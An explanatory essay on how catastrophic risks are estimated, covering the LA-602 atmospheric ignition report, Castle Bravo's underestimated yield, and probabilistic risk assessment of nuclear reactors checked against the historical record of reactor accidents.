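LA-602 concentrates on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. Oxygen and argon nuclei are more stable and would yield little energy. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can form magnesium and a fast helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The average energy that each nitrogen nucleus gains per second is

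gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and v is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross section σ is the target area that one nucleus presents to another for a reaction. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds in the hot gas, and the factor of ½ appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

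Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen striking nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set it at 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which is roughly the physical size of the nuclei. In effect they assumed that any two nuclei that would touch if they flew straight on react, even slow ones that would really repel each other before they met. The gain is then about 420,000 × √T MeV per second, where T is the temperature in MeV. (Physicists often give very high temperatures as energies, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.)

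Energy is lost when hot nuclei pass it to the electrons around them, which radiate it away as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. Even if a much larger volume of air trapped the radiation, the reactions would not keep going, because at such temperatures the radiation would absorb far more energy than the reactions could provide. The electrons settle at the temperature at which they radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and that temperature determines the loss.

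The report's safety factor is the rate at which the air loses energy divided by the rate at which nuclear reactions heat it. As long as the factor is above 1, the air cools.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Besides using a large cross section, they assumed that the products of each reaction leave all their energy on the spot instead of carrying some of it into cold air. They also considered clouds of steam over the ocean, which would add hydrogen, and found that hydrogen nuclei could not react with nitrogen more readily than they had already assumed for nitrogen alone. Physicists had measured the cross section for nitrogen reacting with neutrons and helium nuclei, and even at its peaks it was only about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of the assumed value.

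Even on these assumptions, the safety factor stays above 1 at every temperature, but it falls as the air gets hotter. It is about 2.5 as the temperature approaches 10 MeV and, according to the report's abstract, only about 1.6 just beyond that. The abstract calls this decline the one disquieting feature of the result.

The report gives two further reasons for confidence that the atmosphere would not ignite. First, heating enough air to such a temperature would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned. Second, in a fireball of that size, escaping radiation would hit electrons and take still more energy from them, a process called Compton scattering. The report estimates that this would stop the burning once the wave had travelled roughly 100 metres.

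The report's ending is less confident than its opening. It leaves open a remote chance that the atmosphere could burn in a more complicated way than the one the report analyses. According to the report, the shock and radioactive contamination could be catastrophic worldwide even if the reaction stopped within a few hundred metres. Further work is described as "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

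Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood did some of that work at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory three decades later. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (Weaver and Wood, 1979), they asked what any wave of nuclear burning would need to travel indefinitely through an atmosphere or an ocean, rather than following one kind of burning. They considered waves in which the gas is about as hot as the radiation in it and waves in which the gas is much hotter, and concluded that neither Earth's air nor its oceans can sustain one. An ocean could burn only if it had about twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as Earth's oceans do, and igniting it would take an explosion of 20 million megatons.

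### Three in a million

The number most often cited in this story is a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would destroy the world. It comes from "The bomb—the end of the world?", a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. As Nautilus recounts it, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if calculations put the chance of catastrophe below three in a million. The number was therefore a threshold for stopping, and in Buck's account the calculated risk was slightly below it.

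Later writers changed the figure as they repeated it. Scientific American gives it as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large. In 1975 the physicist H. C. Dudley used Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn that the danger had been real. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. A proposed "Compton constant" for AI is named after the figure.

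No known calculation supports the probability attributed to Compton. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability of ignition. Someone could turn the ratio into a probability by estimating how likely it is that the true reaction rate exceeds the assumed one by a factor of 1.6, or that the atmosphere could burn in a way the report does not cover, but there is no sign that anyone did. Compton may have had an unpublished estimate from 1942 or 1943, but a recollection printed fourteen years after Trinity is weak evidence for one, and it does not include a method for calculating the number.

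Bethe concluded that ignition is impossible, so there is no probability to calculate. His conclusion follows if the physics is right and the list of reactions is complete, but the calculations in LA-602 could not show how likely it is that either assumption is wrong.

### An incomplete list at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The test, Castle Bravo, yielded 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues report a predicted yield of 4 to 8 megatons and cite the test as a case where experts used a flawed model even though they understood the theory and knew the stakes were high. On their account, the designers neglected lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, which supplied most of the energy.

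The missing process is a reaction, although they describe it as a decay. A fast neutron breaks a lithium-7 nucleus into a helium nucleus, another neutron and a nucleus of tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. In *A Measurement of the Li7(n, n'α)T Cross Section for Several Neutron Energies*, Wyman and Thorpe (1958) of Los Alamos report how readily this happens with neutrons of 4 to 15 MeV. Their measurements support the mechanism, but on their own they cannot establish how much of Bravo's extra yield came from it.

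If the usual explanation is right, the answer was wrong by a factor of two to four because the model left out one reaction, even though the reactions it included may all have been correct. This is the kind of mistake that worried Konopinski, Marvin and Teller.

However, the designers had not relied on the prediction alone. In *Castle Bravo*, a specialist history of the test, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) found that the scientists running it had asked Los Alamos for an upper limit as well as a best estimate. Eleven days before the shot, Los Alamos replied that a yield as large as the one that occurred was "not expected but should be allowed for in safety considerations". The task force used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already set the distances for aircraft on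 his own assumption that the yield might exceed 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have prevented immediate deaths.

Bravo's yield exceeded the designers' estimate but stayed within the upper bound. Even so, about 665 islanders received too much radiation, and Ord and colleagues report that a Japanese fisherman died after fallout reached his boat. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the high yield worsened the fallout but did not cause it. They note that a later 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud almost as high and wide as Bravo's, and conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Rongerik even at the expected yield. The task force had discussed Rongelap at the midnight briefing before the shot and wrongly judged that the fallout would not reach it, an error that a correct bound on the yield could not fix.

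### How much a physical limit can prove

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not need a measured cross section because physics limited how large it could be. Two nuclei can react only if they come close together, so their size gives a reasonable ceiling on how often they do. Similarly, according to the official history of the Manhattan Project, written soon after the war, the electrical forces between nuclei were among the best understood phenomena in physics. Without such a law, the figure of 2 barns would have been a pessimistic guess rather than an upper limit.

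How reassuring a margin is depends on the assumptions behind it. LA-602's factor of 1.6 would be alarming if it rested on best estimates, since the Bravo prediction was off by more than that, but it rests on a reaction rate that is probably much too high. If nitrogen nuclei reacted with each other only as readily as they do with neutrons, the factor at the same temperature would be about 25. An error in a cross section could plausibly eliminate a margin of 1.6, but not the RHIC review's margin against black holes, which was a factor of 10²².

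A large margin does not help against a process that the calculation leaves out. In 1946, before the first underwater nuclear test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman raised this with Bethe. Bridgman worked on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he doubted that even the best mind could imagine everything that might happen so far outside past experience. Weaver and Wood's approach partly answers him because it uses a condition that every self-sustaining wave must meet. If that condition really is general, it covers even kinds of wave that nobody has thought of, which a proof that one kind dies out would not. Work on hydrogen bombs also supplied practical evidence, because their designers found it hard to make fusion spread even on a small scale, with chosen fuels in carefully arranged devices.

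## How a reactor's core damage frequency is calculated

Physicists could show that burning air loses heat faster than it gains it, but engineers cannot rule out a meltdown in the same way, because a reactor's fuel will melt if every means of cooling fails. They instead calculate how often this would happen, using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which derives the frequency of an accident from the frequencies and probabilities of the events that would lead to it. The main result for a power reactor is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year in which the fuel overheats and is damaged.

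An analyst works out the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk: the scenarios, their likelihood and their consequences. How far the analyst traces the consequences depends on the decision being made. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes three levels of analysis in its guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. Level 1 stops at damage to the core. Level 2 covers whether the containment building holds in each core damage accident, and how much radioactivity escapes if it does not. Level 3 estimates the injuries, cancers and contaminated land that the release would cause, taking into account wind, rain and evacuation. Each level uses the results of the one before, so an accident that the analyst overlooks at Level 1 is also missing from the other two.

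### From a power cut to a damaged core

The analyst first lists initiating events, which are disturbances that force the plant to respond, such as a broken pipe, a fire or an earthquake. For each one, they estimate a yearly frequency and draw an event tree. The tree branches at every system or human action the response needs, with one branch for success and one for failure. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with the core either safe or damaged.

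Take the loss of electricity from the grid, which matters because a reactor that has shut down usually still needs power for its cooling pumps. Suppose that a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. (The numbers here are illustrative, although Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the NRC, use the same frequency in an example of their own.) The plant has two emergency diesel generators. Either can run the pumps, and each has a probability of 0.02 of failing when needed. If both fail, the staff must restore power before the fuel overheats, and the probability that they do not manage it is 0.1. The event tree then has three ends:

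| Sequence after the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.05 × (1 − 0.02²) | 0.04998 | Safe |
| Both fail, power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.02² × 0.9 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | Safe |
| Both fail, power does not return in time | 0.05 × 0.02² × 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Damaged |

On these figures, this sequence would damage the core about once in 500,000 years.

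The analyst can get the generator's 0.02 from a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes and joins them with "or" and "and" gates. An "or" gate is used when any one of the causes is enough. For example, a generator supplies no power if it fails to start, stops while running, or is out of service for maintenance. If those causes have probabilities of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.005, the analyst adds them to get 0.02. (Adding double-counts cases where two causes occur together, but the overestimate is negligible when the probabilities are small.) An "and" gate is used when the failure requires all of the causes, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent.

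A computer then combines the trees and lists the minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of failures that is enough to damage the core, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. In the example, each of the two generators can fail in three ways, so there are nine cut sets, one for each pair of generator failures. Each set also includes the loss of outside power and the failure to restore it, which makes four failures in total.

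Cut sets with few members often reveal a weakness in the design. If both generators drew fuel from one tank, an empty tank would stop them, and the list would include a set with only three members. Idaho National Laboratory teaches PRA students to name the layers of defence that would have failed in cut sets of different sizes.

### Failures with a shared cause

Squaring 0.02 assumes that one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. Real generators are often the same model, and the same crew may maintain them, so one mistake can disable both, which is called a common-cause failure. Analysts can include some shared causes, such as the fuel tank, in the fault tree. They account for the rest with a parameter estimated from past failures.

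The simplest version, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures strikes all the components at once. If that share is 5%, the probability that both generators fail is

0.05 × 0.02 + (0.95 × 0.02)² = 0.001 + 0.000361 ≈ 0.00136,

and the frequency of core damage from the sequence is

0.05 × 0.00136 × 0.1 ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

A shared cause behind one failure in twenty has more than tripled the calculated frequency. It also makes extra equipment much less useful. A third generator would cut the frequency by a factor of 50, to 4 × 10⁻⁸, if failures were independent, but only to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ if 5% of them share a cause.

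The share is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches*, studied pairs of emergency diesel generators that fail while running. They used a related measure, the fraction of failure events in which both generators fail, which is currently 0.0138 for the US industry. They counted 52 generator failures in the historical database, which at that rate should include less than one joint failure on average. They add that analysts can disagree about how to classify an event, and that an industry-wide figure is slow to reflect new equipment or better maintenance at a particular plant.

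### Adding the sequences and their uncertainty

A full PRA contains thousands of sequences. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all those that end in core damage:

core damage frequency ≈ Σ (initiating-event frequency × probability of the failures that follow).

Siu and colleagues collected estimates for 61 American reactors. The estimates covered fires, floods and outside hazards as well as equipment failures during power operation, and the totals ran from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, with a median of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. They warn against comparing totals from studies that differ in scope. Early studies, for example, considered only reactors running at power, until a French study showed that under some conditions the risk could be comparable when a reactor was shut down or at low power.

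Every input is uncertain, and PRA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. The first comes from chance, since even an analyst who knew a generator's exact failure probability could not know how many of its next hundred starts would fail. The second comes from not knowing that probability exactly, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. To carry the second kind through the sum, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution over its possible values. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times.

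The result is a probability distribution for the core damage frequency, and its mean can be well above its median. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the analyst is 90% sure that the frequency lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per year. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, as PRA often assumes, the median is 10⁻⁵ but a few high values pull the mean up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. There is about a 76% chance that the true frequency is below this mean. The NRC compares the mean with its numerical guidelines, partly because the mean reflects those high values, unlike the median.

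The analyst must also account for uncertainty that two inputs share. Suppose the two generators are identical and have the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. The average is still 0.02, but the average probability that both fail is (0.01² + 0.03²)/2 = 0.0005, not 0.02² = 0.0004. This raises the result of the original example by a quarter, before any allowance for common causes.

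Errors in different inputs partly cancel in the total, so its range is narrower than the range for a single sequence. In most of the full studies from the 1980s that Siu and colleagues examined, the 95th percentile was still about ten or more times the 5th. These ranges mostly cover uncertainty about the inputs. Analysts usually test uncertainty about the model by rerunning it with different assumptions, and they rarely quantify the possibility that they have missed a sequence.

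PRA also differs from the calculations about colliders and atmospheric ignition in that it aims for a realistic estimate. Those calculations were meant to give an upper bound, so physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. PRA analysts need to compare one accident sequence with another, and if they treated fires pessimistically and pipe breaks realistically, a plant might spend its money on the wrong repair. They do use pessimistic assumptions at first, to screen out sequences that are unimportant even under those assumptions, and then analyse the rest more carefully.

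### Why the parts have a record

By the rule of three, it would take about 1.5 million accident-free reactor-years to show directly that an accident happens less than 2 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. PRA instead estimates the frequency of an accident nobody has seen from data on events that happen every year. At the rates in the example, a fleet of 100 reactors would lose outside power about five times a year. If each plant tested its two generators monthly, there would be 2,400 test starts a year across the fleet, and about 48 of them would fail.

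Pooling these records requires the components to be similar enough that a failure at one plant is evidence about those at another. Siu and colleagues consider this roughly true of components such as pumps but not of whole plants, whose risk depends on details of design and operation. The records also don't show how component failures combine to cause an accident. Engineers use their knowledge of the plant to map those combinations in event and fault trees.

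Analysts usually begin with an industry-wide record of failures and update it with a plant's own experience. Suppose the industry's record shows 20 failures in 1,000 starts and one plant's shows 1 in 100. If the analyst gives every start equal weight, the updated probability of failure is 21/1,100, or 0.019. The plant's better record lowers the estimate only slightly, from 0.02, because it covers far fewer starts. Experiments can supply data that normal operation rarely does, such as how often a fire makes equipment switch on or off by itself.

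Human error is harder to quantify, because crews have hardly ever faced the conditions of a severe accident. Analysts break a task into steps and estimate the chance of a mistake at each. Bui and colleagues' study of generator maintenance models whether workers notice a fault, decide to act on it and repair it properly. They found that the chance of a poor repair contributed more to the uncertainty about joint failures than the physics of the metal did. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has objected that risk studies assume plant workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. If that is right, this underestimate would affect the results for many accident sequences, because people operate and maintain most of the equipment.

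When records and tests can't supply a probability, analysts ask experts to estimate it. *Modeling Dynamic Risk Perception Using Large Language Model (LLM) Agents* (2025) notes a long dispute over whether such judgements can give precise numbers, although most researchers now accept them when analysts use them with care. In the one partial check so far, Siu and colleagues report that early studies relied on judgement for the frequencies of initiating events and that later statistics gave lower values, so the experts had erred on the side of caution. But this check covers only events common enough to count later, and analysts most need expert judgement for rarer ones.

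### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers wanted a figure for core damage for decades before they could calculate one. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, set up a safety committee led by Edward Teller, who had earlier raised the question of atmospheric ignition. In *WASH-1400*, a history published by the NRC, Bartel (2016) reports that the committee proposed keeping the public at least 0.01 × √P miles from a reactor, where P is the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium for weapons, therefore needed a zone five miles in radius. The resulting zones extended beyond Hanford's boundary, even though the site was large and remote.

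The Commission also relied on design-basis accidents. A designer listed the events that seemed credible, such as a loss of outside power, and showed that the plant could withstand each one. A meteor strike was possible but did not count as credible. Engineers judged which events were credible without calculating any probabilities.

In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works proposed examining each event in a chain leading to disaster and combining the results, a method close to modern PRA. Within eight months the company concluded that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and its failure data did not suit the calculation. Bartel adds that the statisticians and the reactor engineers did not understand each other's fields. In 1957 the Commission published alarming estimates of what a major accident might do, but it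 had no way to calculate how likely one was.

Fault trees, which came from the Minuteman missile programme in the 1960s, offered a way to estimate how often core damage would occur. In 1972 the Commission began the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. The newly created NRC published the final version in 1975.

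By the time of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record could only show that the frequency of core melts was below about one in 67 per reactor per year. The study estimated a frequency of about one in 20,000, some 300 times lower than that bound. For the 100 reactors that the industry expected to have by 1980, this meant a chance of about one in 200 per year. The study also combined possible releases with weather and population data, and estimated that an accident killing ten or more people soon afterwards would happen once in three million years at each reactor. Only about one core melt in 150 would therefore be that serious.

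The study changed engineers' views about which accidents mattered. They had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study showed that small breaks could contribute more to the risk. It also drew attention to human error, common-cause failures and equipment that the rules did not class as safety equipment.

The NRC publicised a broader conclusion, stated in the study's Executive Summary, that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident. A later table estimated that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 cancers a year, with most of them appearing over a few decades. According to the summary, nobody could prove that the list of accidents was complete, but the team was unlikely to have missed one that would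 significantly change the risk.

Representative Morris Udall, whose committee dealt with nuclear matters, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, which the summary put at a factor of five in either direction. It blamed thin data in many cases, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. It also found that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some sound criticism of its draft, and that the study was written so unclearly that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning.

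The group nevertheless thought that, with adequate data, fault trees and event trees were the best available way to estimate accident probabilities. The NRC accepted the group's findings in a policy statement of January 1979. It withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA where data and techniques allowed. Its staff had already searched for decisions that relied on the study and found only three matters that needed another look.

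Ten weeks after the statement, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the study had identified the main weaknesses behind that accident, which restored the study's reputation. The accident supports the study's list of weaknesses more than its figure of one in 20,000, because a single accident is weak evidence about a frequency.

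### Safety goals and fixed rules

Rasmussen's team had left it to society to decide what risk was acceptable. In 1986, the NRC answered that question for the United States with two safety goals. An average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their total risk of prompt death from other accidents. The cancer risk from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The Reactor Safety Study put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at about one in 1,600, so the first goal would allow a reactor to add a yearly risk of death of about one in 1.6 million.

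Checking these goals directly takes a Level 3 analysis, so the NRC uses simpler measures. It uses core damage frequency for the cancer goal. For the prompt-death goal, it uses the frequency of a large early release, in which radioactivity escapes before people nearby can evacuate or take shelter. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* gives the targets as 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for a large early release. Siu and colleagues found estimates of up to 3 × 10⁻⁵ for such a release, which is above the target, but the median for the 55 reactors they examined was about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

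In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a risk study of five plants that dealt more openly with the uncertainty that Lewis's group had criticised. It gave distributions for the core damage frequency instead of only single values. It also reported separate results for two rival sets of estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, so that readers could see how much the results depended on the choice. Together with industry studies, it showed the importance of fires, earthquakes and long power failures. It also showed that the main dangers vary so much from plant to plant that a national average is a poor guide to what a particular plant should fix.

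Because the totals are so uncertain, the NRC often relies on differences between them. If a plant's owner wants to change its maintenance schedule, analysts run the same model with and without the change. An error that affects both runs equally mostly cancels out. The NRC treats an increase in core damage frequency of up to about 10⁻⁶ per year as small. In the worked example with common-cause failures, raising each generator's failure probability from 0.02 to 0.022 would add about 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, just inside that limit.

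In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC encouraged more use of PRA, but as a complement to its fixed design rules. Even a plant whose calculated risk is very low must meet the regulations, keep its safety margins and have several independent layers of defence. A containment building can hold back radioactivity even from an accident that the analysts never thought of, so these requirements give some protection against accidents missing from the trees.

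PRA has led the NRC both to add rules and to relax them. Studies showed that a complete loss of alternating-current power could contribute heavily to the risk, and in 1988 the NRC began to require every plant to withstand such a loss for a set time. It later relaxed its rules on controlling explosive gas in some containment buildings, because PRAs had shown that the required measures would not work in the accidents that posed the most risk.

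The NRC has since carried out a full Level 3 study of a site with two reactors. Its analysts found that newer pump seals and FLEX, the industry's strategy of keeping portable emergency equipment, both reduce the calculated risk. In 2026, Bui and colleagues described PRA as still central to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants, but largely static and short of data. They are trying to estimate common-cause failures by simulating how equipment wears out and how crews maintain it. For one brass coupling in a diesel generator's oil system, the simulated fraction of joint failures was 0.0023, about a sixth of the industry value. But that coupling accounted for only one of the 52 recorded failures, so the overall estimate fell by 1.6%.

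New reactor designs need such methods most, because they have little or no operating history. In 2016 Siu and colleagues reported that calculated core damage frequencies for new designs ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. These are mostly well below the figures for existing plants, partly because designers have learned from earlier PRAs. However, the lower a design's calculated frequency, the more that figure depends on several safeguards not failing together. Bui and colleagues point out that data on a new design are scarcest for these joint failures.

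## How reactor forecasts compare with accidents and near misses

Engineers can check their forecasts against three major accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Each accident shows whether analysts had thought of the sequence of events that damaged the core. Together, the accidents provide a rough check on the forecast frequencies, and the far more numerous near misses provide another.

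### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened as designed, but the valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps automatically started replacing the water, but a rising level gauge led the operators to think the system was too full. They cut the flow, and about half the core melted.

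The Reactor Safety Study had warned that small leaks and human error could matter more than a large broken pipe, so the general type of accident at Three Mile Island was no surprise. The study mostly considered how often a crew would omit a required step, and paid less attention to operators who make things worse. A crew that misreads the situation and turns down a working safety system is harder to model, because a crew could make so many different mistakes. The study had also examined only two reactors, neither built by Three Mile Island's manufacturer.

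Parts of the accident had already happened at two other plants from that manufacturer. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, in September 1977, a relief valve of the same kind opened nine times and then stuck open. At Rancho Seco in California, six months later, faulty instruments showed water in steam generators that were boiling dry, so the operators were slow to act. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the Davis-Besse event would have led to core damage, and a 3 in 10 chance for the Rancho Seco event. Lewis's review group had recommended in 1978 that the NRC analyse such events as they occurred, and the NRC began to do so in 1979, the year of the accident.

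### Chernobyl

No published PRA covered the type of reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, so there was no forecast to compare with the accident. On 26 April 1986 the staff were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the cooling pumps. They had disabled several protective systems and withdrawn most of the control rods. In that state, extra steam in the core increased the reactor's power, and inserting the control rods also increased it briefly because of their graphite tips. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, which inserted the rods, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

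An event tree for a Western reactor treats shutdown as a safety function that either works or fails, but at Chernobyl, inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor helped to cause the explosion. A PRA that relied on the designers' description of the plant would probably have missed this. Soviet engineers had noticed the effect in 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but the plants had not corrected it. According to *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), all the major accidents had forerunners of this kind.

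### Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the outside power to Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. It disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators, according to *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014). Three reactors melted down over the next few days.

Analysts had long known that a lengthy loss of power was among the greatest dangers to such reactors, but they had underestimated the tsunami. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres, and this one reached about 14. In 2008 the owner's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not raised its defences by 2011. Japanese risk studies had concentrated on failures inside the plant. Analysts also usually modelled one reactor at a time, so their studies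 did not cover a crew dealing with several failing reactors on the same flooded site.

Raju uses the generators to illustrate what is wrong with PRA. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing 12 of the 13 together would be about 10⁻¹¹. Competent analysts raise this figure to allow for common causes, but they estimate the allowance from past generator failures, which mostly come from causes such as shared maintenance mistakes. They have to include a tsunami separately, as an initiating event with its own frequency. If that frequency is missing or far too low, better generator data won't correct the result.

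The same wave seriously flooded Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast. One of the four outside power lines survived, and the staff used it to keep the reactors under control. Wheatley and colleagues describe Daini as a true near miss.

### Counting the accidents

The observed rate of core damage depends on what counts as core damage. Raju lists eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted, in 15,247 reactor-years of operation worldwide by the end of 2012. Five were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, two were at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), and one was at Greifswald in East Germany (1989). Wheatley and colleagues count only the first five, and mention a common definition that requires at least 1% of the core to melt.

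The table gives the rate for several ways of counting. The intervals come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. The regional rows use Wheatley and colleagues' reactor-years and their narrower list of accidents.

| What counts as an event | Events | Reactor-years | Events per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reactor on Raju's list | 8 | 15,247 | 5.2 | 2.3 to 10 |
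| Raju's list, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 3.9 | 1.4 to 8.6 |
| Each reactor in the three major accidents | 5 | 15,000 | 3.3 | 1.1 to 7.8 |
| The three major accidents | 3 | 15,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 to 5.8 |
| Reactors outside Eastern Europe | 4 | 12,600 | 3.2 | 0.9 to 8.1 |
| Accidents outside Eastern Europe | 2 | 12,600 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| Accidents in the US, Canada and north-western Europe | 1 | 9,800 | 1.0 | 0.03 to 5.7 |

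The last row would triple if it included Saint-Laurent. Raju argues that each Fukushima reactor should count separately, because each contributed its own years of operation to the total. That is correct for the rate, but it makes the interval too narrow, because the formula assumes independent events and a single wave caused all three meltdowns.

No power reactor is known to have melted its fuel since 2011. Reactors worldwide have accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation every year since Raju's count, and including those years would lower the worldwide accident rates by about a quarter.

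The rate rises much further if less serious accidents are included. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) uses the International Nuclear Event Scale, whose highest level, 7, includes Chernobyl. In a randomly chosen five-year period, the historical frequency of a level 7 accident somewhere in the world is 14%, and the probability of at least one accident at level 4 or above is 67%.

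These rates are higher than the forecasts. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which is also the median that Siu and colleagues found for American reactors. At that rate, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 0.75 accidents on average. The probability of three or more would be about 4%, so luck is a possible but weak explanation. However, the study considered only American reactors, and the United States had one meltdown in about 4,300 reactor-years. Under the forecast, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time is about one in five, so the American record alone does not contradict it.

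A forecast of one core melt per 100,000 reactor-years fits the accident record much worse. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that at this rate, the world's 15,000 reactor-years would have produced only 0.15 core melts on average, with an 86% chance of none.

### Should the plants be pooled?

Raju directs his criticism at the still lower figures that manufacturers gave for reactors they hoped to sell to India. Areva estimated a core damage frequency of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per year for its EPR design and Westinghouse 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave 10⁻⁷ for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. Raju starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, and then updates on n accidents in T reactor-years. The probability that the true rate is no higher than a very small forecast λ is then approximately

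(λT)ⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

With six accidents in 15,247 reactor-years and a forecast of 10⁻⁷, this comes to about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

That result rules out 10⁻⁷ as the average rate for past reactors, but the manufacturers were making claims about new designs. No EPR or AP1000 was operating when Raju's data ended. He tries to answer this objection with a model in which reactors become steadily safer, by up to a factor of 50 since the early days of the industry, and the forecasts still fail. But Westinghouse's figure is nearly 800 times lower than his observed rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, and the model excludes most of that improvement by assuming a limit of 50. It is reasonable to doubt that a new design could be 800 times safer, but accidents at old plants cannot show whether it is.

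Raju also argues that the industry's position on liability shows it does not believe its own numbers. This is weaker evidence, because a company could believe that a major accident is extremely unlikely and still refuse to accept a liability that would bankrupt it. Wheatley and colleagues put the average cost of a core damage accident with a possible large release at around 100 billion dollars.

Other critics have reached similar conclusions from the accident record. On its page *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE International quotes a statistical study by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, which said that empirical analyses had "almost universally" found that PRA dramatically underestimates the risk. Wheatley and Sornette later co-wrote the 2018 paper, which is less critical of recent PRA figures.

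Defenders of PRA reply that a worldwide average describes no actual plant, because reactors differ in design, site and management, and owners have improved them after each accident. The NRC's list of the most serious American near misses supports the claim that reactors differ, since one plant, Davis-Besse, appears on it seven times. These differences also mean that some plants may be much riskier than the average.

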